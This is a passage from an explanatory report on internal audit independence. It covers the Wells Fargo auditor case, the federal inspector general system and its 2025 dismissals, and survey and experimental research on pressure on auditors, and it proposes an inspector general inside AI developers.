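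The penalties also eventually shrank. The OCC first sought $2 million from Julian and $500,000 from McLinko, then imposed $7 million and $1.5 million. Both men appealed to the federal appeals court in Washington but settled in April 2025 for $100,000 and $50,000, along with personal cease-and-desist orders (OCC, 2025), so the court never ruled on the findings. The agency later settled with Russ Anderson for nothing, down from $10 million, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*. A chief auditor at another bank could conclude that personal liability is real, since the case took over five years of Julian's life, but that the final penalty may be small.

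Julian had a direct line to the directors and could have warned them, but according to the OCC, he told them that controls were generally effective. Its findings describe no executive who kept him away from the audit committee.

### Paper compliance

Banks object that detailed rules produce documents instead of better judgement. The Financial Services Forum's *Comment Letter on OCC Heightened Standards Proposal* (2026), written for the eight largest US banking groups, argues that the heightened standards put "documentation and process adherence" ahead of finding and reducing risk. According to the Forum, directors spend their time approving what the rules list while examiners check that they did. The Forum wants the OCC to withdraw the standards, or at least make them non-binding guidance.

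The OCC's present leadership largely agrees. On 30 December 2025, the OCC (2025) described its own standards as extremely prescriptive and proposed raising the size threshold from $50 billion in assets to $700 billion. That would cut the number of banks covered from 38 to eight, although the agency could still apply the standards to a smaller bank with highly complex or risky operations. Banking Dive counted 19 comments, and most of the trade groups wanted full withdrawal or non-binding principles. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) include no final version of the proposal as of 2 December 2026, so the $50 billion threshold still applies.

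Examination has already become narrower. On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation finalised a rule that directs examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and limits how far back they may look (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The rule also sets a higher threshold for formal criticism and leaves banks to manage more of the lesser risks themselves (Sanneh, 2026, *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*). An examiner who thinks a chief auditor is too close to management may now find it harder to criticise this formally unless she can connect it to a likely financial loss.

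Defenders of the standards reply that the standards are modest and that banks' past conduct justifies them. A May 2026 letter to the OCC, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cites the "reckless risk-taking" before the 2008 crisis. Small banks, which have little to gain from looser rules for their larger competitors, also objected. Their trade association, the ICBA, argued in its *Letter to the OCC Regarding Its Proposal to Modify the Threshold* (2026) that a $700 billion threshold goes far beyond what is safe.

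The Wells Fargo case partly supports both sides. The bank had a charter, annual plans and quarterly reports to directors, and none of them exposed the misconduct, which supports the Forum's view. But the OCC did not punish the auditors for missing paperwork. Julian pointed to a strategy of 100,000 audit hours and to "business monitoring", in which auditors followed developments in the retail bank without testing its controls. Hsu looked at what those hours covered and found that they left out account opening in branches. The required reports helped him do this, because they recorded what Julian had told the committee and when.

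The Forum's preferred test, material financial harm, would have been hard to apply in time. In 2015 the visible damage was mostly improper fees and unwanted accounts, and the OCC only later estimated that the bank had lost more than $3 billion. An examiner who had to show a likely material loss before criticising the auditors might not have acted until the scandal had already caused one.

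## The inspector general's answer: a second reporting line outside the organisation

Bank examiners work for an outside agency, so they know only what a bank shows them or what they think to ask about. For federal agencies, Congress instead placed an auditor, the inspector general, inside the agency and required her to report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. Her office audits the agency's programmes and investigates fraud and misconduct.

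Congress chose this design after it found ordinary internal audit inadequate. Some agencies already had audit and investigation units, but congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement and weak auditing at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. Congress gave that department an inspector general in 1976, and the Inspector General Act of 1978 extended the model to 12 federal bodies. The Senate committee behind the Act wanted to remove the "inherent conflict of interest" that arises when auditors work for the person whose programmes they audit, according to *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), a primer from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. There are now 70 inspectors general, 63 of them under the Act.

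The Act leaves some of that conflict in place, because the agency head still supervises the inspector general. But section 403 of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* allows only the agency head or his immediate deputy to do so, and neither may "prevent or prohibit" the inspector general from starting, carrying out or finishing an audit.

| Matter | Inspector General Act | The IIA's dual line |
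|---|---|---|
| Appointment | President nominates and Senate confirms (33 offices); agency head appoints (30 offices) | Board authorises |
| Stopping an audit | Agency head may not, with limited exceptions such as national security | Board works with management to prevent interference |
| Records | Legal right of access, backed by subpoenas | Board works with management to provide access |
| Budget | Congress sees the inspector general's own request | Board approves |
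| Regular reports | Agency head, Congress and the public | Board and senior management |
| Urgent problems | Agency head must forward her letter to Congress within seven days | Senior management, then the board |
| Removal | President or agency head, after 30 days' notice to Congress with reasons | Board authorises, with no notice to outsiders |

### How the second line works

Twice a year, by the end of April and October, the inspector general gives the agency head a report on her office's work, including recommendations the agency has not carried out. The agency head must send it to Congress within 30 days and make it public within 60 days of receiving it. He may attach comments but may not alter the text. The inspector general also posts individual audit reports on her office's website within three days of giving them to the agency head. Under the IIA's Standards, a company's chief executive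 can't rewrite an auditor's finding either, but if he persuades the directors to ignore it, people outside the company may never hear of it.

If the inspector general finds "particularly serious or flagrant" abuses or deficiencies, she must report them to the agency head immediately rather than wait for the half-yearly report. The agency head then has seven calendar days to pass her letter to Congress unaltered. The possibility of such a letter may be useful by itself, since it gives the agency head a reason to fix the problem first.

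The budget rules also let Congress see when an inspector general and the president disagree about her funding. Suppose she asks for $50 million and the president's budget offers $40 million. The budget must show both figures, along with her comments if she believes the lower amount would "substantially inhibit" her work. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that a congressional investigation questioned whether presidents were consistently showing the inspectors' original requests. An inspector general can put her case to legislators who do not run the agency, whereas a company's chief audit executive can contest a budget cut only before the company's own directors. Inspectors general at the larger agencies also have a separate account for the money Congress approves, which makes it harder for the agency to spend it on something else. Those at smaller agencies usually lack this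 protection.

Under the U.S. Code's *§ 403. Appointments*, an inspector general at a larger agency earns a fixed rate on the government's executive pay scale plus 3%. She may not receive a cash bonus, so the agency head can't use one to punish her, as a chief executive can with a head of internal audit under the IIA's Standards. She also gets legal advice from her own counsel or another inspector general's, so she doesn't have to rely on the agency's lawyers to tell her what she may investigate.

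At smaller agencies, the person or board whose work the inspector general audits also appoints her. A former general counsel of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, argued that inspectors general are more independent the further their appointer is from the agency. Critics reply that presidential appointment can politicise the job and that Senate confirmation can leave it empty for long periods. At smaller agencies run by a board, two-thirds of the members must agree in writing before the board can remove the inspector general, a further safeguard that the IIA's Standards lack.

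### Removal and the 2022 amendments

The Act has never required a president to prove misconduct before dismissing an inspector general. The president has to notify Congress, but for a long time he could give very little explanation. At least one federal court accepted a notice in which the president said only that he had lost confidence in the inspector general, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2024).

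In December 2022 Congress amended the Act to require a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons", 30 days before a removal. It also restricted placing an inspector general on leave during those 30 days, which had been an easy way around the waiting period. The president must now give 15 days' notice of such leave or determine that the inspector general's presence at work poses a threat, for example to other employees or government property.

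The amendments also limit who can replace an inspector general who has been removed. The designated deputy normally takes over. If the president prefers someone else, that person must have recent experience in an inspector general's office. The acting inspector general must tell Congress within 15 days of the removal what work was under way. This makes it harder to end an investigation quietly by firing the person in charge.

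President Biden was the first to use the new procedure. In March 2024 he notified Congress that he would remove the inspector general of the Railroad Retirement Board, and he placed the official on leave immediately under the exception for threats. The White House gave background on an investigation by other inspectors general that had found "credible evidence" of abusive treatment of staff. Senator Chuck Grassley complained that the reasons lacked detail, but Congress had a notice it could dispute, and it could check the explanation against an investigation that the White House had not run.

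### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, President Trump dismissed a large group of inspectors general without notifying Congress. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, his personnel office sent each of them a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings.

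Counts of the dismissals differ. The Congressional Research Service gives 18, while the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump* uses the widely reported figure of 17. Minority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee counted 19. Their list included the Treasury Department, where the White House had tried to dismiss a deputy from a post he did not hold, as the legal publication Lawfare pointed out. The deputy stayed at work, and without the Treasury their count would also be 18.

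Eight of the dismissed officials sued in February 2025, including the inspectors general of the Departments of Defense, State and Veterans Affairs. They asked the district court in Washington to declare the dismissals ineffective, stop the government from obstructing their work and award back pay. On 24 September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that the president had violated the Act, but she refused to reinstate them. If she had reinstated them, the president could have lawfully removed them again after giving 30 days' notice. "[I]nability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm," she wrote, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025).

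Her reasoning about the harm to the eight officials is hard to fault, but it leaves the notice rule with little force. The 30 days' notice mainly benefits Congress, which can use the time to question the reasons for the removal, defend the inspector general or find out what the inspector general was investigating. But the plaintiffs had to show an injury to themselves, and losing a month in office looked small. A president can therefore ignore the rule and keep most of what he gains by doing so.

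Reyes left open whether the eight could obtain other remedies and paused the case until the Supreme Court ruled on a related dispute about the president's power to remove officials. When proceedings resumed in July 2026, she told both sides to prepare for motions for summary judgment, which would let her decide the case without a trial. The docket showed no appeal as of 22 July 2026.

### What the Supreme Court decided

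The related dispute concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission. Trump had dismissed her although the law allowed removal only for cause, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 that this restriction was unconstitutional. It also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected commissioners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

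The decision dealt only with trade commissioners, so its effect on inspectors general must be inferred. The removal clause that Trump ignored restricts how a president dismisses an inspector general, but not whom he dismisses or why. The government's supporters can argue that even a month's delay interferes with a power that belongs to the president alone. Eric Soskin, a former inspector general of the Department of Transportation, had already sided with the government in the *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (2025), which argued that removal at will is the "overwhelming default rule" and that the narrow exceptions do not cover this case.

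Inspectors general have some grounds to argue that *Slaughter* does not cover them. The Court described executive power partly as carrying out a mandate from Congress "against private parties", while inspectors general spend much of their time examining the government itself. The Court also did not settle how far Congress may protect "inferior officers" from dismissal. These officers work under someone who answers directly to the president, as inspectors general appear to do. At least one lower court has declined to read *Slaughter* as abolishing every limit on dismissals. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman upheld civil service protections in a prosecutor's case and warned that the government's theory would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system, as Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge*.

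*Slaughter* does more to weaken a proposal that was common before the decision, which was to strengthen inspectors general by letting presidents dismiss them only for cause. Congress could still pass such a law, but it would face a serious constitutional challenge.

### Evidence from vacancies and results

The dismissals left many offices without a permanent head, which had long been a common problem. GAO's *Inspectors General Information on Vacancies and IG Community Views on Their Impact* (2018) found that 53 of 64 offices had at least one vacancy between fiscal years 2007 and 2016. The total time without a permanent inspector general ranged from about two weeks to six years.

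GAO also surveyed nine acting inspectors general and a random sample of staff from offices that had lacked a permanent head for more than a year. At least eight of the nine said that their temporary status had no effect on planning and conducting work. Among staff, 49% to 69% saw no effect on this work, depending on the question, while 8% to 24% saw a negative effect and 6% to 13% saw a positive one. About 36% of staff thought that having an acting head hurt morale.

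GAO also asked permanent inspectors general about the independence of acting ones, and 50 answered. Most did not think acting inspectors general were inherently less independent, but a similar majority thought they appeared less independent, especially if they were applying for the permanent job. An applicant seeking the president's nomination has a reason to avoid embarrassing the administration.

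These results are mildly reassuring about career deputies who fill in after an inspector general leaves. They are weaker evidence about the effect on audits, because GAO asked people for their opinions and the nine acting inspectors were judging their own performance. The survey also came before the mass dismissals. GAO's *Inspectors General* (2020) raises more concern about acting inspectors who also hold a management job in the agency. An employee who wants to report wrongdoing may stay silent if she thinks the acting inspector will give her name to other managers.

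Conditions have worsened since then. The Congressional Research Service describes persistently high vacancies in 2025 and 2026 and cites reports of political appointees in management positions inside some inspectors' offices. It also mentions an early analysis which found that the number of reports from some offices fell dramatically in the first half of fiscal year 2026. Budget and staff cuts across the government may explain part of that fall, so the dismissals may not be the only cause.

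The second line also depends on shared infrastructure. A council of inspectors general, funded mostly by their offices, runs the website that collects their reports. In September 2025 White House budget officials withheld the council's funds. Although the offices have separate budget accounts, the shared website and several inspectors' own sites went offline until the money arrived in November. Until then, the public could not easily read many of the reports or use some of the online forms for reporting fraud.

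Supporters of inspectors general usually point to the money they save. Ervin, in *The Astounding Accomplishments of the Inspector General Community in 2025*, cites nearly $66 billion in potential savings for fiscal year 2025, which agencies realise only if they act on the recommendations. House Oversight Committee Democrats (2025) put the return for fiscal year 2024 at $18 for every dollar spent. These figures don't show how much the reporting line to Congress contributed, since internal auditors without one also find waste. Watchdog groups complain that such measures reward offices for counting outputs, such as how many people attended a training course, rather than more useful results, such as how many of them found work.

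### An inspector general inside an AI developer

Published proposals for an inspector general inside an AI developer are scarce. Schuett's 2023 argument for internal audit at these companies is probably the closest, and it relies on a direct reporting line to the board. Adapting the Inspector General Act would mean deciding who would take the place of Congress and whether the company or the government would choose the inspector general.

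The main argument for such an office resembles the one bank supervisors make about depositors. If a model helps someone carry out a cyberattack, most of the victims will have had no say in choosing the developer's directors. A regulator could act for them, but it may not know that a company is using a risky model internally. An inspector general inside the company could find out and would have a duty to tell the regulator.

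In the earlier example, a developer's engineers used a new model before the safety team finished testing it. If the developer had an inspector general, the chief executive could add a comment to her report saying this was only a documentation delay, but the regulator would also read her original finding. The finding would probably wait for the half-yearly report, because the completed tests found nothing alarming. If the tests had shown that the model could plan serious attacks, and managers had let the engineers keep using it, she could send an urgent letter. The regulator would have it within seven days, well before the launch in three weeks.

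The most practical objection to outside reporting is confidentiality. A full audit report might describe how to defeat a safeguard or steal the model's weights, and a regulator or legislative committee could leak it. The rules for intelligence agencies offer a partial answer. If the president wants to remove the CIA's inspector general, the advance notice goes only to the congressional intelligence committees, and the law does not expressly require that inspector to publish audit reports. An AI developer's inspector could likewise send sensitive findings to a few cleared officials and publish a summary. Letting the developer stop an audit on national security grounds, as some agency heads can, would be riskier than restricting who reads the report, because the developer could describe almost any work on its most advanced models as a security matter.

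A second reporting line might also make employees less candid. Inspectors general can refer suspected crimes directly to the Department of Justice, so an engineer who skipped a test may fear prosecution if she admits it. She might put less in writing, and the auditors would then learn less than they do now. A developer could reduce this risk by limiting the inspector to audits and leaving criminal investigations to the authorities. But some employees would probably say more. GAO argues that people who fear retaliation come forward only if they trust the inspector to protect their identity, and they may trust someone who also reports outside the company more than an auditor whose bonus the chief executive decides. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

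The events of January 2025 make political capture a serious concern. A president who could appoint and dismiss an AI developer's inspector general would have an official with broad access inside a powerful private company. He could use her to harass a company that had criticised him, or replace her if she found fault with a model his administration wanted to use. Sending the reports to an independent commission might not help much, because after *Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss its members too.

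Most of this danger comes from government control over the inspector's job, and the government doesn't need that control to receive her reports. An AI law could adapt the rules for inspectors general at agencies run by boards. The developer's directors would appoint the inspector general. To remove her, two-thirds of them would have to agree in writing, and they would have to give the regulator and a legislative committee 30 days' notice with specific reasons. Sending her reports to both bodies would make it harder for one administration to suppress them. However, directors might choose someone agreeable, and a regulator could only object afterwards.

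Restricting a private employee's dismissal probably would not raise the constitutional problem in *Slaughter*, so Congress could go further and require good cause. Congress would also need to specify what happens if a company ignores the procedure. A judge agreed with the eight inspectors general that the president had broken the law, but did not reinstate them because they stood to regain only 30 days in office. A developer's inspector would have a stronger claim if the law kept her in her post, with full access to records, until 30 days after the company gave proper notice.

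## The sceptics' answer: management keeps the power whatever the chart says

A law could keep an AI developer's inspector general in her post, but she would still spend her working days among the people she audits. Sceptics think an auditor serves the people she depends on day to day. Executives know what the organisation is planning, influence her career and may see her every week. An audit committee might meet four times a year and give internal audit half an hour each time, a total of two hours a year. The sceptics therefore expect her to treat the chief executive as her real boss, whatever her formal reporting line.

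### Auditors who put the top manager first

The research closest to this view is Roussy's *Internal auditors' roles* (2013), which analysed 42 in-depth interviews with experienced internal auditors in Quebec's public administration. She found that they acted as protectors, who served as a shield and kept secrets, and as helpers, who supported the organisation's performance and gave guidance. They saw serving the top manager and the organisation as their main job, and thought they had to put that manager ahead of the audit committee. Roussy concluded that they were not the watchdogs regulators expect.

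These auditors had developed a looser idea of independence, which Roussy calls "grey independence", and did not think they had given theirs up. Roussy (2025) later defended this compromise in *L'audit interne*, a brief to a public inquiry into Quebec's car insurance corporation. She argued that internal auditors will never be as independent as external auditors, and that this is acceptable because they know the organisation better in return.

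Interviews suit this subject because auditors filling in a questionnaire may just give the official answer about whom they serve. But 42 people from one province's public sector can't show how common the attitude is elsewhere. The attitude may also depend on the committee. In her brief, Roussy warns that auditors will soon regard the committee as the "fake boss" if its chair doesn't build trust with the head of internal audit.

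### How often executives press auditors

In *The Politics of Internal Auditing*, Patricia Miller, a Deloitte partner and former IIA chair, and Larry Rittenberg, an emeritus professor at the University of Wisconsin, study what they call political pressure. They surveyed 494 chief audit executives in North America, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *"Pervasive" pressure challenges internal audit's objectivity* (2015), and held a focus group and 23 interviews, according to slides by Miller.

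Accounting Today's *Corporate Pressure Threatens Objectivity of Internal Auditors* reports that 54.7% of the chief audit executives surveyed said they had been told at least once to omit or modify an important finding. In the same survey, 49.0% said they had been told to stay out of a high-risk area, and 31.5% said they had been told to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against somebody.

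Rittenberg told reporters that the pressure came from all parts of the organisation, including chief executives and operational managers, and that no single function stood out. Rittenberg's *Ethics and Pressure* reports on the IIA's larger global survey of early 2015, which 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries answered. Of the chief audit executives, 29% said that at some point in their careers someone had directed them to suppress or significantly modify a valid finding. All respondents who had felt such pressure were then asked where it came from, and they could name more than one source.

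| Source of the pressure | Named by chief audit executives | Named by staff auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 38% | 15% |
| Operations management | 25% | 21% |
| Chief financial officer | 24% | 11% |
| Board of directors | 12% | 7% |
| Internal audit department | 9% | 44% |
| Audit committee | 6% | 5% |
| Company lawyers | 6% | 4% |

Chief audit executives most often named the chief executive as a source of pressure, and this is the manager the IIA would prefer them to report to administratively. Some of the pressure came from boards and audit committees, which the IIA relies on to protect auditors.

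The global survey's 29% is only about half of the North American survey's 54.7%, though Rittenberg thinks the two agree. Region doesn't explain the gap, since North American auditors in the global survey reported about as much pressure as the average. The wording may explain part of it. The global question covered significant changes to valid findings, whereas answers to the North American one could also include an executive's request to correct a mistake. The North American survey was also short and about political pressure, so it may have attracted more people who had experienced it.

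Even the lower figure suggests that pressure is common. But both surveys counted instructions over whole careers, so they don't give a yearly rate or show how many auditors obeyed. In one of Miller and Rittenberg's cases, the IT director of a large American retailer wanted key findings deleted from a report. The chief audit executive reported them anyway, and said the quality of the audit work had settled the dispute.

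### Influence without an instruction

Executives can often get what they want without telling an auditor to change anything. The simplest way is to control what the auditor knows, because auditors can only ask for records they know exist. Miller describes a chief audit executive who took an issue to the board over an executive's head and was then shut out of key executive meetings. She also describes a chief executive who, on a lawyer's advice, refused to meet the head of audit to avoid direct knowledge of a problem.

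Exclusion seems to be the most common penalty. In the global survey, auditors described what had happened to them or their teams after they stood their ground. A third reported exclusion from meetings and 18% a loss of opportunities, while 4% reported budget cuts, 1% a demotion and 1% a pay cut.

In the running example, suppose the developer's chief executive stops inviting the chief audit executive to launch meetings after her finding about the 140 engineers. She keeps her budget, charter and job, so the directors have nothing to vote on. But she no longer hears when the next model will be ready, so she can't plan an audit around it. She could report this to the board as a possible impairment, but the chief executive could reply that the meetings had nothing to do with internal audit.

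The prospect of promotion into management gives executives a second kind of influence over auditors. An auditor who hopes to run a business unit in two years may be auditing her future boss. Christopher, Sarens and Leung (2009), in *A critical analysis of the independence of the internal audit function*, compared questionnaire answers from Australian chief audit executives with earlier research and best-practice guidelines. The threats to independence they identified included using internal audit as a stepping stone to other jobs, treating the auditor as a "partner", and letting the chief executive or chief financial officer approve internal audit's budget and contribute to its plan.

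Their method can identify arrangements that depart from recommended practice, but it can't show that an ambitious auditor went easier on anyone. Some of these arrangements also have benefits. Roussy's brief lists the training of future senior managers among internal audit's contributions, and she thinks the chief executive should have a say in the audit plan. Still, the IIA's protections do little about promotion. A board can veto the dismissal of a chief audit executive, but it doesn't usually decide whether an internal auditor gets a job in the sales division. One chief audit executive in Miller's research was threatened with the loss of future job opportunities if the audit continued.

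Management can also influence auditors through evaluations and pay. It was ultimately responsible for evaluating 49% of chief audit executives in the global survey, and 61% in North America. Even when the board formally does the evaluation, it may add little. Simon Nyazenga, the head of internal audit at a Zimbabwean gold-mining company, told Rittenberg that management usually writes the review and the audit committee usually accepts it. Pay cuts are rare, but some auditors said their department's pay had stayed frozen while other employees got raises, which an executive can explain more easily than a cut. The OCC's rule that a bank's audit committee must approve the chief audit executive's pay would help her, but it doesn't cover her staff.

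Executives can also influence what the audit committee hears and when. Roussy criticises committees that see the auditors only a few times a year, under one of the last agenda items, when some directors may already have made up their minds. In one of Miller's cases, an executive gave the chief executive and the board his version of events before the chief audit executive could present her results, which swayed the outcome. The developer's chief executive could do the same by phoning the committee chair the night before the meeting and describing the breach as a paperwork delay. The chief audit executive would then have to use her half-hour to dispute an account the chair already believed.

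Auditors also shape what the committee hears about their own work. For *Internal Audit*, Roussy and Rodrigue (2018) interviewed chief audit executives and experienced auditors about how chief audit executives manage impressions in their annual reports to the committee. A chief audit executive who wants to look effective has a reason to say little about the audits that management obstructed.

The last mechanism, self-censorship, operates before anyone writes a report. Roussy's brief describes "public secrecy", a term from Radcliffe's research on public-sector auditors in Canada, as the art of knowing what not to know. An auditor senses that a subject is politically sensitive and, perhaps without realising it, chooses her audits, questions and requests so that she never learns anything awkward about it. At the AI developer, the auditors might offer the research division a workshop on release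 procedures instead of checking its access logs. They would then never make the finding about the 140 engineers, so nobody would need to suppress it. Roussy points out that advisory work doesn't automatically lead to a report to the audit committee, so the committee might not even hear about the workshop.

Self-censorship can also affect how auditors interpret what they find. Everett, Neu and Rahaman (2012) argue in *Les vérificateurs internes « sur la crête »* that ideology and politics influence what auditors count as fraud or corruption. They use the collapse of the telecoms company WorldCom and Canada's sponsorship scandal to show how these influences can undermine an auditor's independence and judgement.

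Surveys about pressure largely miss self-censorship because nobody gives an instruction. The closest evidence is that 44% of pressured staff auditors named their own department as a source of the pressure. Rittenberg suggests that many of these auditors were inexperienced and had raised trivial issues or written up their findings badly. A sceptic would suspect their bosses of removing findings that executives would dislike. The survey had no question about the reason, so either explanation could be right.

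### Pressure as a reason for board protection

The profession uses the same evidence to argue for its own rules. Rittenberg considers it vital that the board or audit committee has the final say on appointing and removing the chief audit executive, because managers may suppress findings. On this view, it is encouraging that the usual penalties are mild, since an executive who could fire an auditor would have less need to keep her out of meetings. However, demotions and pay cuts may also be rare because auditors give in before managers resort to them.

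The profession can also point out that many organisations have never given auditors this protection. In the global survey, a board or committee had the final say in appointing the chief audit executive in 65% of organisations, but only 49% in the public sector. In an older survey of listed companies by the IIA and the consultancy Protiviti, described in Insurance News' *Australian corporates fail test of auditor independence*, the chief financial officer could dismiss internal auditors at 15% of the companies and set their scope and budget at 23%. Some of the pressure recorded in surveys may therefore have fallen on auditors whose boards had never taken on these powers.

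Miller and Rittenberg themselves found that a strong relationship with the audit committee's chair was key to reducing the effects of management pressure. Rittenberg concluded that many smaller public companies, government bodies and large charities need independent, paid audit committees, according to the Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (2015).

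Sceptics reply that this assumes a committee willing to act. Miller and Rittenberg found committees that did not want to hear bad news, and others that were formally independent but dominated by their chair or the chief executive. An auditor with such a committee has few alternatives, and Rittenberg couldn't think of anyone they had interviewed who wanted to become a whistleblower. A good committee may not last either, since a new chief executive or a few new directors can quickly change what an organisation tolerates. A direct line also doesn't help if the auditor doesn't use it to give a warning, as the OCC found in the Wells Fargo case.

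This evidence cannot settle the argument, because none of these studies compares similar auditors with different reporting lines. Rittenberg breaks down the answers about pressure by region, rank, sex, age, certification and department size, but not by reporting line. The share of chief audit executives who reported pressure, 29%, might have been higher or lower if more of them had answered to a board. Experiments and statistical studies that compare reporting lines are better suited to testing whether they make a difference.

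Christopher and colleagues, whose work best supports the sceptics, also think reporting lines matter. The significant threats to independence they list include the lack of a functional reporting line to the audit committee and the committee's lack of sole responsibility for appointing, dismissing and evaluating the chief audit executive.

Roussy wants Quebec to make the IIA's recommended position for internal audit compulsory in its public bodies. She also wants audit committees to use their authority much more. She recommends a private session with the head of internal audit at every meeting, fairly frequent contact with the chair between meetings, and members who understand internal audit. Quebec's law on state corporations requires expertise only in accounting or finance.

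Her approach would make the AI developer's directors more likely to notice that the chief executive had shut the auditor out of launch meetings. At each private session, they could ask the auditor which meetings she no longer attends and which audits she considered but did not propose.

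## Does reporting to the audit committee change what auditors report?

The IIA predicts that an auditor will describe problems more frankly when she answers to the audit committee than when she answers to an executive. Sceptics expect her reports to be much the same either way, because executives still have power over her career. Researchers have tested these predictions with experiments on auditors and comparisons between companies, and the results are mixed. In one well-known experiment, auditors toned down their warnings when the audit committee was going to receive them.

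### How common each arrangement is

Most heads of internal audit in North America already report functionally to a board or audit committee, but their administrative reporting lines vary widely. The figures below come from the IIA's *North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026), which surveyed 370 audit heads in late 2025. Financial firms have their own row and are excluded from the other sectors' rows.

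| Sector | Functional line to board or audit committee | Administrative line to chief executive | Administrative line to chief financial officer | Administrative line to another executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial services | 95% | 47% | 21% | 28% |
| Listed companies | 95% | 9% | 78% | 11% |
| Private companies | 83% | 7% | 65% | 28% |
| Nonprofits | 79% | 27% | 33% | 37% |
| Public sector | 67% | 60% | 9% | 25% |
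| All | 85% | 35% | 38% | 23% |

The IIA's example of an impaired auditor is one who has to audit her own boss's department. Something close to this is normal at listed companies, where more than three-quarters of heads of audit report administratively to the chief financial officer, who approves their expenses. Heads of audit at listed companies planned to devote 34% of their audit work to financial reporting, which is the CFO's responsibility. Much of that work is testing accounting controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom frauds.

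Financial firms are much more likely to have internal audit report to the chief executive, as the Federal Reserve prefers. Only 9% of listed companies outside finance do so. The overall share was 35%, the same as in the previous year's survey. *What Lies Beneath the Pulse*, a column in Internal Auditor, called that figure "not good enough", because auditors need the chief executive to listen to them.

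The high figures for functional reporting probably overstate boards' power. The survey defined functional reporting to include approval of the chief audit executive's evaluation and pay, but in the IIA's 2015 global survey, management evaluated most North American chief audit executives. Practice may have changed in ten years, but some respondents probably report to boards with less authority than the definition implies.

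### Experiments with the audit committee as the audience

In a typical experiment, researchers give experienced auditors an invented case and ask for a judgement, such as how likely fraud is. The researchers tell a randomly chosen half that they report to the audit committee and the other half that they report to management. Random assignment should spread cautious and bold auditors roughly equally across the two groups, so if the groups give clearly different answers, the reporting line is the likely cause.

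Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, ran an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors, varying whether they reported to the audit committee or to management and how much fraud risk the case contained. The auditors felt more personal threat when reporting a high risk to the committee than to management, and this led them to give the committee lower ratings of the fraud risk. Ege (2013), in *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, attributes the result to auditors' fears that the committee would overreact and that management would retaliate.

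The AI developer's chief audit executive has reason to share both fears about her finding on the 140 engineers. The directors might panic three weeks before a launch, and the chief executive, who decides her bonus, would know that she had alarmed them. If the finding went only to him, she might feel safer calling it serious, since he could fix the problem quietly.

This result is the hardest to reconcile with the IIA's expectation that reporting to the committee makes auditors bolder. But it doesn't quite support the sceptics either, because reporting to the committee did change what the auditors said. Ege concludes more narrowly that reporting to the committee may backfire if management can still punish the auditor, so the committee also needs control over her appointment and pay. On that reading, many companies have the least safe arrangement, in which the auditor must take bad news to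 the directors while an executive decides her bonus.

The experiment was limited because nobody's job was at risk and the auditors had no history with the committee they were told to imagine. Some may also have adjusted the rating for how they expected the reader to react, without meaning to hide anything. For example, a manager who hears "high risk" might order more tests, while a director might call a lawyer.

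In an experiment published in 2015, Boyle, DeZoort and Hermanson varied whether the head of audit reported primarily to management or to the chair of the audit committee. Auditors gave higher, more cautious ratings of control risk, the risk that a company's controls will fail, when the head of audit reported primarily to the committee chair. This result is closer to what the IIA expects. The effect was weaker for fraud risk, which Norman and colleagues had measured.

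The same researchers also varied what internal audit told the public. Some participants read that it published nothing, which is the normal practice. Others read that it published a description of its activities, an assurance report on the company's controls, or both. Fraud-risk ratings were higher with an assurance report, but not with a description of activities alone. This gives some support to the idea behind inspectors general, that auditors behave differently when outsiders will read their conclusions. It also suggests that outsiders need to see conclusions about the controls, not just a list of completed audits.

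The two experiments may disagree because they used different cases, or because auditors think about a committee differently when its chair is their boss's boss than when they must deliver the bad news to it themselves. Either way, auditors don't respond to an audit committee consistently in one direction.

Other experiments found little or no effect. Stewart, de Zwaan and Subramaniam (2009) found in *Internal audit involvement in Enterprise Risk Management* that a strong relationship with the audit committee did not make Australian auditors more willing to report a problem to it. Auditors may also judge some problems more leniently than others. In *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency* (2018), auditors assessed a weakness either in one process or in the "tone at the top", the example that senior managers set. They were less likely to call the problem with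 senior managers a material weakness, the most serious grade, even though it can affect every process in the company.

### Auditors who expect to become managers

The sceptics' worry about auditors who hope for promotion is strongest at companies that use internal audit as a training ground for future managers. *An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground* (Hoos, Messier and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the reporting line affects such auditors.

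Researchers gave 79 experienced auditors from the gaming industry a case about a large investment that management wanted and the audit committee did not. They varied whether the case described internal audit as a training ground or not, and whether the auditors reported to senior management or to the committee. The auditors rated the business risks and then recommended for or against the investment.

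Where internal audit was a training ground, auditors who reported to management gave risk ratings that suited management better than the ratings of auditors who reported to the committee. Otherwise, the ratings did not differ significantly by reporting line. Reporting to the committee therefore appeared to help mainly where auditors had a strong reason to please executives.

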